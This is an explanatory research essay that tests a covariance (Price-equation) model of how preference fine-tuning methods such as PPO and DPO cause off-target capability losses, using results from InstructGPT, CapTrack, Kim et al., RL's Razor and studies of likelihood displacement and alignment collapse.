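On at least one test, most of InstructGPT's decline came before the preference stage. DROP is a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, scored from 0 to 100 by how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8, and the model tuned with PPO 13.1. Training on demonstrations therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the decline, and the preference stage for the remaining 2.7 points.

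Ouyang and colleagues published the same scores for two smaller models. The brackets give the change from the supervised model:

| Parameters | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 13.3 | 14.7 (+1.4) | 14.7 (+1.4) |
| 6 billion | 13.2 | 12.3 (−0.9) | 10.6 (−2.6) |
| 175 billion | 15.8 | 13.1 (−2.7) | 15.2 (−0.6) |

PPO raised the smallest model's score and lowered the largest model's. A covariance model is consistent with this, because each model has its own gradients, but using it to predict which model would gain would have required measuring those gradients. The table has only one score per model, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

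The last column shows the remedy that Ouyang and colleagues tried, which was to mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, a coefficient $\gamma$ controls the weight of the pretraining text, and setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,L, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

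The first update changes capability $k$ by approximately $\eta\,\nabla c_k^\top M(\nabla R + \gamma\nabla L)$. The extra term, $\gamma\nabla L$, helps a capability only if weight changes that improve prediction of pretraining text also improve that capability. This seems to have been true for the largest model on DROP, where it recovered most of the performance it had lost. The six-billion-parameter model did worse with the extra text than without it.

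Even with the remedy, a side effect could change sign during training. Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long as usual, with three random seeds. It scored above GPT-3 on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD v2, early in training and slightly below by the end.

On two tests of social bias, preference training with PPO partly reversed the effect of supervised training on demonstrations. The tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, for example with different pronouns, and record the entropy of its choice, which is high when the model has no strong preference for either version. For the largest model with a plain prompt, entropy on Winogender fell from 0.735 to 0.503 after supervised training, then rose to 0.618 after PPO. On CrowS-Pairs, it fell from 0.410 to 0.241, then rose to 0.326. Entropy measures how certain the models were,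 but determining whether they were well calibrated would require comparing that certainty with their accuracy.

Other models have lost capabilities, as InstructGPT did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and got the best results from model merging.

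### Instruction tuning and DPO compared

*CapTrack* measured how further training changed 52 metrics in seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. The models were trained on legal or medical data mixed with general data, using instruction tuning, DPO, or one after the other. The metrics cover competence (such as knowledge and reasoning), default behaviour (such as length, formatting and willingness to answer) and execution (such as following instructions and using tools). Changes are percentages of each model's original score, so a fall from 70 to 63 is a change of −10%.

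In the main runs, instruction tuning used five times DPO's learning rate, which alone could have caused larger losses. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The average change was −12.66% for instruction tuning and about −2.5% for DPO.

These averages could mean that DPO moved the models a shorter distance in the same direction as instruction tuning, or that it moved them in a different direction. If only the distance differed, DPO would have the same side effects as instruction tuning, all smaller by the same proportion. Tool use is a counterexample, because in the Qwen models it fell by 5.3% after DPO, with no comparable loss after instruction tuning. In the Llama models, it fell by 7.2% after instruction tuning, with no comparable loss after DPO.

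Multilingual ability fell more than any other measure of competence, by about 9% under DPO and by as much as 29.4% under instruction tuning. The losses were mainly in the Llama and Qwen models, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such losses. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests.

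The same legal data affected the three families very differently. These are the average changes after instruction tuning:

| Metric | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of responses | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

DPO's effects also varied by model family. Refusal of unsafe requests weakened by 7.1% in Llama and 1.1% in Qwen. Model size had no consistent effect. The covariance model allows for such differences because the shared-parameter covariances depend on the weights.

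When DPO followed instruction tuning, some of the lost abilities returned. In the Llama models, coverage rose from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it, and instruction following rose from 13.5% below to 1.7% below. A covariance matrix for the original model would not have predicted these gains, because instruction tuning had changed the weights and therefore the gradients. A matrix for the instruction-tuned model might have predicted them.

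However, the recovery may have a simpler cause. According to the published settings, the DPO loss always used the original model as its reference, apparently even when training started from the instruction-tuned model. If so, the loss would tend to restore the original model's relative preferences between responses, whatever the new comparisons rewarded. Repeating the experiment with the instruction-tuned model as the reference would separate this effect from the effect of the comparisons.

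The researchers also replaced the legal data with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3, a public collection. This did not reduce the losses overall. Mathematics and reasoning declined slightly more, while the models handled rephrased questions better. A covariance model predicts that new training data will change which capabilities suffer, but the evidence here is indirect because the published comparison averages the results of instruction tuning and DPO.

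### Which comparisons cause the most forgetting

Kim and colleagues asked whether some preference pairs do more damage than others. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and scored each pair on three features:

- **Reference margin:** the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in average log-probability per token under the reference model. Large margins in either direction count as risky, and positive ones count for more.
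- **Length difference:** the difference between the two responses in number of tokens, regardless of which is longer.
- **Word similarity:** the overlap in vocabulary between the pair and a sample of general benchmark questions.

For each feature, they sorted the pairs into five equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group with DPO. They then measured the average loss on five benchmarks, in percentage points:

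| Group | By reference margin | By length difference | By word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest score) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| 5 (highest score) | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

Forgetting rises with the reference margin across all the groups, although most of the increase comes in the last one. It also rises with the length difference, apart from one reversal. Forgetting shows no consistent trend with word similarity. The largest loss is in the second group, and the other four differ by only 0.22 points. A difference of two answers on the 164-question coding benchmark would produce a gap of that size.

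Kim and colleagues expected similar vocabulary to cause conflict, because preference pairs that share words with the benchmarks should affect many of the same weights. But the two-weight example showed that shared weights don't determine whether a benchmark score rises or falls. Word similarity did predict how well the models learned the preferences. Accuracy on unseen comparisons rose by 3.80 points in the group with the least similar wording and by 1.67 points in the group with the most similar.

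The covariance model explains why none of the three features can forecast a particular capability. At the start of DPO, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has the same weight in the loss gradient, whatever its reference margin. Using the influence $u_k$ defined earlier, the first update changes capability $k$ by

$$\Delta c_k \approx \frac{\eta\,\tau}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_k(x,y_w) - u_k(x,y_l)\big].$$

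A preference pair's effect on a capability depends on whether the preferred response has a higher or lower influence on that capability than the rejected one. Pairs with a large margin or length difference may produce larger gradients, since unlikely tokens and long responses tend to. But margin and length difference are the same whichever capability is measured, so they cannot distinguish a loss in coding from a loss in mathematics.

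Kim and colleagues also compared several methods of choosing 5% of the pairs. One of them, OGS, keeps examples whose gradients are orthogonal to the gradient of the capabilities to be protected. This is close to a test of the covariance model, under which training on these examples should cause no first-order change in those capabilities. In helpfulness training, models lost less with OGS than with a random 5% (1.07 points against 2.09 for Llama, and 0.83 against 1.13 for Qwen). In harmlessness training, they lost more with OGS (1.62 against 1.08 for Llama, and 2.03 against 0.70 for Qwen).

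This mixed result is only weak evidence against the covariance model. OGS was designed for supervised training, so the researchers gave it only the preferred responses. It kept $u_k(x,y_w)$ near zero but ignored $u_k(x,y_l)$, the other half of the formula. Training also lasted three passes through the data, long enough for the starting gradients to go out of date.

### Changing the reward

The most useful figures in Kim and colleagues' study are the results of training on all the helpfulness pairs or all the harmlessness pairs. The reference models and training settings were the same, so only the preferences differed. The changes are in percentage points:

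| Benchmark | Llama, helpful | Llama, harmless | Qwen, helpful | Qwen, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −2.6 | −3.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −9.9 | −6.4 | −6.0 | −2.8 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | −2.1 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | −3.7 | −5.5 | −4.9 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −8.6 | −8.3 | −0.2 | −3.3 |

The covariance model fits Qwen's results well. Helpfulness training harmed Qwen's coding, harmlessness training harmed its mathematics, and each left the other skill almost unchanged. The coding loss was only eight questions and could be partly chance, but the mathematics loss was 44 questions.

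The Llama results fit a simpler account, in which both rewards have similar side effects. Llama's average loss was almost the same under each reward (5.35 and 5.42 points), and the losses were mostly on the same benchmarks. Across the five benchmarks, the changes under the two rewards have a correlation of 0.85 for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen, though correlations from so few benchmarks are very rough. Someone who had seen Llama's helpfulness results could have predicted its harmlessness results fairly well by assuming they would be the same, without using any covariances.

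*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), which used PPO to train models on rewards built from simple components, provides further evidence that the reward matters. One version of the reward lowered performance on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks, by about 12.3 points. Also removing the component that rewarded relevance to the question lowered it further.

The side effects depend on the algorithm, even when the preferences are the same. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the same supervised version of LLaMA-7B separately with four methods on one mix of general and safety data. Besides PPO and DPO, they used KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad without pairing them, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training and uses no reference model. On prompts unlike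 those in training, DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers. PPO and DPO gave the safest, while ORPO's safety dropped sharply.

Another language model judged most of these qualities. It agreed with human annotators on 98% of safety judgements but only 78% of factual accuracy judgements, so the safety results are more reliable. Safety was also part of the training signal, so it was not an off-target capability. Each algorithm weights the responses differently and so produces a different update. A covariance forecast can account for these differences, but only if the forecaster knows the algorithm as well as the preferences.

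### Safety training and reasoning

*Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) studied models that reason at length before answering. Training a model to reason made it less safe, and safety training afterwards restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability. A symmetric covariance matrix predicts that if selection for reasoning lowers safety, selection for safety also lowers reasoning, which matches the direction of both changes.

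The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The covariance matrix is symmetric for a given set of weights, but the two stages started from different weights. The safety stage may also have undone part of the earlier reasoning training, as later training often does.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and that better safety went with larger losses of general capability. Its description of the experiment includes no comparisons or reward model, so the experiment apparently did not use preferences either. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a later finding that safety data with shorter reasoning traces gives a better trade-off between safety and capability, so at least part of the loss may depend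 on the form of the safety data rather than its safety content.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in performance, or as zero if performance stays the same or improves. Random errors therefore push the average tax up. If safety training had no true effect and each measured change had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average tax would be 0.4 points. Tests of a covariance model need the signed changes.

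### Evidence for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay by alignment researchers, argues that RLHF makes leading models more capable. It points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its untuned version, and that the major developers all use RLHF because it helps them compete. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that RLHF improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

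Much of this gain is on-target. People who compare responses usually reward helpful ones, so the training signal directly rewards some capabilities. The difference between GPT-4 and its untuned version also reflects both instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning.

Later results do not clearly support a threshold at 10 billion parameters. The losses that Kim and colleagues reported are consistent with one, since both of their models were smaller than that. But the smallest InstructGPT model improved on DROP while the largest got worse, and *CapTrack* found no consistent effect of size in models of up to 80 billion parameters.

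A model can improve at one skill even when its average score falls. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen on 5% of the helpfulness pairs, chosen by a method called NICE, its mathematics score rose by 3.4 points, while coding fell by 4.9 and instruction following by 3.5. Its average score fell by 0.9 points. The covariance model predicts mixtures of gains and losses like this one. However, NICE selects examples that suit a target task, and the researchers had reserved some benchmark questions for methods that needed them, so the gain in mathematics may not have been entirely a side effect.

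### KL divergence as a rival predictor

The strongest rival to the covariance model is also much simpler. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence on the new task. They calculate it by averaging over the original model's responses, so the two policies appear in the opposite order from the penalty in RLHF:

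$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Their most striking result comes from a small image network, not a language model. The network first learned to classify clothes and handwritten digits. They then trained it further on the digits, counting any answer of the right parity (odd or even) as correct, and measured how well it still recognised clothes. They varied the training method and learning rate, with about 500 runs and checkpoints for each method. When forgetting was plotted against the KL divergence, all the results lay close to a single curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%.

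An experiment tested whether the divergence was just a marker for the training method. Supervised training on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and averaged how much its performance fell on six unrelated benchmarks. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in this average. The model forgot much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training that reached the same accuracy on the new task, and it also diverged less from the original model. The reinforcement learning rewarded correctness, so these runs do not directly test training on human preferences.

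Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles called Countdown, again with correctness as the reward. For 18 runs on the two smallest models, the KL divergence and the average loss on other tasks had a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. The divergences range from 0.4 to 1,255, and a few extreme values could distort the result, but using their logarithms raises the correlation only to 0.62. Some runs clearly break the pattern:

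| Model and method | Training task | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised on its own answers | Knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen, supervised on a larger model's answers | Knowledge | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama, supervised on its own answers | Countdown | 797 | 25.3 |
| Llama, GRPO | Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The Llama model trained with GRPO had more than 20 times the divergence of the first Qwen model but showed no loss of capability. Divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, since each task uses its own prompts. But the two Qwen runs used the same task, and the run with the larger divergence lost less capability.

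The figures of 71% and 27% are not directly comparable either, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and Chen and colleagues pooled several models and tasks. Both groups agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own current responses. Chen and colleagues ruled out the KL penalty as the main reason, since removing it made little difference in most of their runs.

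DPO does not fit this explanation neatly, because it trains on a fixed set of responses. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a related method, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. Yet in *CapTrack*, DPO caused far less forgetting than instruction tuning. Unlike SimPO, DPO uses a reference model, which may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and data.

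### Why one number is not enough

The KL divergence and the covariance model are partly compatible. Under the assumptions used earlier, the change in a trait among responses to one prompt is $\rho\,\sigma_s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The divergence sets the overall scale, while the correlation $\rho$ differs between traits and determines whether each one rises or falls. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar connection in the weights of their image network, where updates that caused a larger divergence also pointed more closely in the direction that harmed recognition of clothes.

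The divergence alone cannot determine which capability will change. If each capability had a fixed sensitivity, so that mathematics, for instance, lost 2 points for each unit of divergence, all the losses would rise and fall in the same proportions. But helpfulness training lowered Qwen's coding score by 4.9 points and barely lowered its mathematics score, while harmlessness training lowered its mathematics score by 3.3 points and did not lower its coding score. No pair of fixed sensitivities can produce both results, whatever the divergences were. The divergence, like the strength of selection, is also hard to know before training.

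### Which patterns support the covariance model

| Pattern | Relation to the covariance model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In Qwen, different rewards harm different capabilities | Predicted | Each reward has its own gradient |
| One run improves mathematics and harms coding | Predicted | Covariances can have either sign |
| Reasoning training harms safety, and safety training harms reasoning | Predicted | The matrix is symmetric |
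| Model families respond differently to the same data | Permitted | Each model has its own matrix |
| DPO restores abilities lost in instruction tuning | Permitted | The matrix changes with the weights |
| Different algorithms have different side effects | Permitted | Each algorithm produces a different update |
| Orthogonal gradients do not reliably prevent losses | Against | The first-order change should be close to zero |
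| The KL divergence explains much of the average loss | Against | The direction of the update should matter as well as the distance |
| Losses greatly outnumber gains | Against | Nothing in the model favours losses |

The patterns that the covariance model permits provide little support for it, because it could have fit the opposite results just as easily. The last pattern is the most serious problem for the model. When Kim and colleagues trained on all the pairs, 18 of the 20 benchmark scores fell, two stayed the same and none rose. The model can fit this result if nearly all the relevant covariances are negative, but it doesn't explain why they would be.

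A simpler explanation is that earlier training has already brought these capabilities close to a local peak. At a peak, the gradient $\nabla c_k$ is zero, so the first-order covariances vanish. The change then depends on how steeply performance falls away on each side:

$$\Delta c_k \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H_k\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H_k$ measures the steepness and the right-hand side is never positive. Any movement of the weights can then cause a loss, whatever the reward. This would also explain the success of the KL divergence, which for small updates grows with the square of the distance moved, as this loss does. A first-order change grows only in proportion to the distance, and so with the square root of the divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues' curves do not decide between the two, because the quadratic they fitted is flexible enough to approximate either shape.

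Training with the reward reversed would separate the covariance effect from a general loss of capability. Suppose a run that rewards politeness lowers arithmetic by 3 points, and a run that penalises politeness equally strongly lowers it by 1 point. If the two updates are small, equal in size and opposite in direction, the covariance effect changes sign between the runs and the general loss does not. Half the difference between the two changes gives a covariance effect of −1 point in the run that rewards politeness, and their average gives a general loss of 2 points. A covariance forecast can predict only the covariance effect, so if general losses are usually larger, forecasters will need to estimate them separately.

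## Where the comparison with genetics breaks down

Fine-tuning a language model differs from breeding animals, in part because an optimiser can do things that a breeder cannot. Despite the differences described below, the Price equation holds for any two policies as long as the old one could have produced every response that the new one produces. Some of the differences make forecasts unreliable, while others mean only that a genetic term has no exact counterpart in training.

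### One set of weights instead of a population

A breeder starts with many different plants and grows their offspring, whereas a developer has a single set of weights and calculates which way to move them. Because this process has no parents or offspring, heritability can't be estimated from the resemblance between them. The heritability of 1 that applied to responses earlier means only that a text is identical to itself. The population that $JMJ^\top$ describes is a set of copies of the model with randomly changed weights, which is hypothetical unless someone makes the copies.

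Some terms from genetics, such as heritability, aren't needed for language models, but this doesn't change the forecasts. Breeders need heritability because they usually can't see how each gene affects a trait and have to infer the effects from relatives. A developer with access to the weights can calculate the gradient of each capability directly. Selection for height also used up genetic variation in the tall *Brassica* line, whereas training doesn't use up variation in the weights. Variation among responses can run out, but the weights can still move in any direction after any number of updates.

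A calculated update still follows a covariance. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show this for GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ responses to a prompt succeed, and that some feature, such as a particular reasoning step, appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside the KL penalty and some details of the algorithm, the update pushes the feature up or down in proportion to

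$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

The feature spreads if it appears in a larger share of successes than of failures. The difference between the two shares equals the feature's covariance with reward divided by the variance of the reward.

### Covariances that change during training

A forecast for more than one small update needs a rule for how the covariances change. For traits of responses, the optimal policy supplies one. Differentiating the covariance with respect to the strength of selection gives

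$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,s) = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[(r-\bar r)^2(s-\bar s)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar s$ are the averages under $\pi_\lambda$. The covariance rises if responses with extreme rewards, high or low, tend to have the trait. At $\lambda = 0$, a forecaster can measure the right-hand side on the reference model.

In the earlier example of sycophancy, two answers that agreed with the user's mistake earned 3 and −2, and two corrections earned 1 each. Agreement had a covariance with reward of −0.125, but the formula shows that this covariance initially rises by 1.56 per unit of $\lambda$, so it should change sign near $\lambda = 0.08$. The improved forecast for the share of agreeing answers is

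$$\Delta s \approx -0.125\,\lambda + 0.78\,\lambda^2.$$

The rule correctly gives a small fall in the share at $\lambda = 0.1$ and a return to 50% near $\lambda = 0.16$. At $\lambda = 1$ it gives an impossible 116%, when the true share is 79%. The rule therefore extends the range of the forecast, but not as far as $\lambda = 1$.

Covariances between capabilities change with the gradients, and no equally simple formula predicts that change. How fast they change seems to depend on the kind of training. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) approximated the policies of publicly available trained models by multiplying each model's weight change by its gradients before training, then compared each approximation with the actual trained policy. The KL divergence between the two was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning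 on checkable answers, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models after supervised training.

This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, but the calculation used the final weights, so it was not a forecast. A small divergence also means little if the model barely moved. If a tuned policy is only 0.05 nats from its starting point, a forecast of no change is also off by only 0.05 nats. The approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps.

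Other work also supports caution in using the starting gradients. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports that the similarities between gradients shift early in fine-tuning by an amount that depends on the task, and treats the linear theory as a guide to design, not an exact description. Penalizing movement of the weights helps, but in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* the proven upper bound on the error still grows with training time, and too strong a penalty can keep the model from learning its task. G changes too, so breeders forecast only a few generations at a time.

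### Responses too rare to sample

Selection cannot amplify a response with a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that exact zeros hardly ever occur, because a language model normally gives every token some positive probability. Under the strictest definition of a new capability, used in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained model must solve a problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. This definition is almost impossible to meet, because even a model with random weights could solve nearly every problem given unlimited attempts.

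In practice, sample size limits the forecast. If fine-tuning raises a response's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, the response's fitness is 100 million and the Price equation still holds. But a forecaster who draws 10,000 responses from the reference model will almost certainly not see that response.

Training can produce changes of this kind. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used GRPO to train it on problems that often could not be solved this way within the length limit. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve some within 16. It had learned to combine several steps into one valid step. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts,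 the trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model correctly used a combined step that training had never demonstrated or required.

Behaviour can appear without anyone having sampled it. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model takes each correct step with a probability of 0.2, the whole solution has a probability of about one in $10^{14}$. If training on easier problems raises each step's probability to 0.9, the probability of the whole solution rises to 12%. The same arithmetic applies to a crop in which 20 favourable gene variants each have a frequency of 0.2. Almost no pollen grain carries all 20, but after selection raises each frequency to 0.9, about one in eight does, so breeders can obtain plants unlike any in the original field.

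Covariances measured on whole responses can therefore miss a change that covariances measured on single steps, or on gradients, might reveal. For such a change to occur, the model must already have the right components. In the symbol experiment, combined steps became common only if pretraining had included long chains of simplifying steps. The same number of simplifying steps in shorter chains did not work as well.

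The outcome depends on the training algorithm too. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its successes. With a large enough sample, this favours the same features of a prompt's responses as GRPO does, because a feature that is more common in successes than in failures is also more common in successes than in all responses. Although the starting covariances had the same signs, rejection fine-tuning left the model with many more invalid shortcuts and fewer solutions to hard problems than GRPO did.

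A model can also lose solutions during training. Wu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model at least 1,024 attempts per question before and after reinforcement learning. After training, it solved 48 questions that it had never solved before, but failed on 175 that it had previously solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with losses increasingly offsetting gains as training continues. All these experiments rewarded correct answers, so they show what weight updates can do but not how often preference fine-tuning has the same effects.

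### Preferred responses that become less probable

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so the loss can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses.

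They produced it in the simplest possible setting, training each model on one prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (another spelling), Yes |
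| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | No (other spellings), Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Yes (other spellings) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Sure (other spellings), Maybe, No, Never |

Moving probability to another spelling is harmless, but moving it from "No" to "Yes" reverses the meaning. This can happen if the answers lie on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The only way to favour "No" over "Never" along this scale is to push the model toward agreement, which favours "Yes" even more. If the probabilities start at 80% for "No", 15% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", a push of one unit changes them to 41.5%, 57.5% and 1%. This lowers the loss because "No" is now 43 times as probable as "Never", up from 16 times.

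This looks like a failure of the genetic comparison, since selection for a response has made it rarer. In fact, Lande's equation allows it. Treat the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, $c_w$ and $c_l$, as two traits. DPO selects for the first and equally strongly against the second. With a single pair and plain gradient ascent, the first update gives

$$\Delta c_w \propto \|\nabla c_w\|^2 - \nabla c_w^\top\nabla c_l.$$

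The first term is the preferred response's variance in $JJ^\top$, and the second is its covariance with the rejected response. If the two gradients have lengths of 2 and 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the preferred response changes by $4 - 6 = -2$ and the rejected one by $6 - 25 = -19$, in the same arbitrary units. Displacement is therefore a correlated response that outweighs direct selection. Similarly, a scent compound increased in the bumblebee experiment even though direct selection favoured plants with less of it.

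Razin and colleagues derived a score with the same form. It replaces each gradient with the sum of the model's hidden embeddings (its internal representations) over the tokens of a response:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w^\top H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A high CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) score should mean more displacement, and calculating it takes one forward pass over the data before training. The researchers trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On the public dataset UltraFeedback, the score perfectly ranked the groups by how far the probability of the preferred responses fell, while two other measures of similarity did not. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. This fits the formula above, in which the preferred response can fall only if the rejected one has the longer gradient. The score can forecast which data will cause more displacement,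 but not how much displacement there will be.

Displacement can also cause training to have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often, but on the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so they were similar in the way "No" and "Never" are.

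Ren and Sutherland (2024) identify another cause, the squeezing effect, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Pushing down an already improbable response takes very little probability from it but moves a lot from other responses to the most probable one. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. A gradient step of size 1 on their raw scores changes the probabilities to 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The second and third responses lose far more probability than the targeted one. If the second is the preferred response, it needs a strong upward push to stay at 20%.

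Ren and Sutherland tracked different kinds of response while training models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Over eight passes through the data, DPO lowered the probability of almost every response they followed. The exception was the text formed by the model's most probable token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63.

A later study, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026), found the same pattern when running DPO on a model with 410 million parameters. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses widened by 14.45, but the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less probable. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.55. Ren and Sutherland had proposed first training the model on both responses in each pair, so that the rejected ones would no longer be so improbable. When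 Mouiche and Bahi tried this, unrelated responses fell less, by 20.27, but preferred ones still fell by 12.20.

Ren and Sutherland expected less squeezing when the model generates its own pairs, because it rarely samples improbable responses. Displacement can still happen, as it did in the refusal experiment, where the models had generated their own pairs. The problem also occurs outside DPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that correct responses often became less probable when models learned to use tools with GRPO.

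The effect on capabilities is less clear. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and displaced probability can easily go to wrong ones. But Razin and colleagues note that DPO and similar methods have often improved benchmark results, which suggests that displacement is often harmless.

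Displacement invalidates forecasts that assume DPO reaches the optimal policy for a known reward. A finite set of pairs leaves the probabilities of all other responses largely undetermined. PoEM relies on this assumption, which may be one reason it predicted the behaviour of DPO policies poorly. Forecasts based on gradients do not require the assumption.

### Curvature

If a reward has no covariance with a capability, the first-order forecast is no change. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this can be right for the first update and wrong soon afterwards. They wanted to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school mathematics, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their theory has three conditions:

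1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions of weight change.
2. The first updates are almost perpendicular to these directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later updates toward them.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-a - ab$, and suppose that moving $b$ away from zero reduces safety by $4b^2$. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent at first changes only $a$. Once $a$ is positive, raising $b$ also lowers the loss, so $b$ begins to move. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$, so safety falls by about $t^4$. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. If the first update had moved $b$, the damage would have grown as $t^2$, and doubling the time would have multiplied it by four.

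Springer and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as $t^4$. They assume the starting model is already optimal for safety, which puts it at the kind of local peak described in the previous section.

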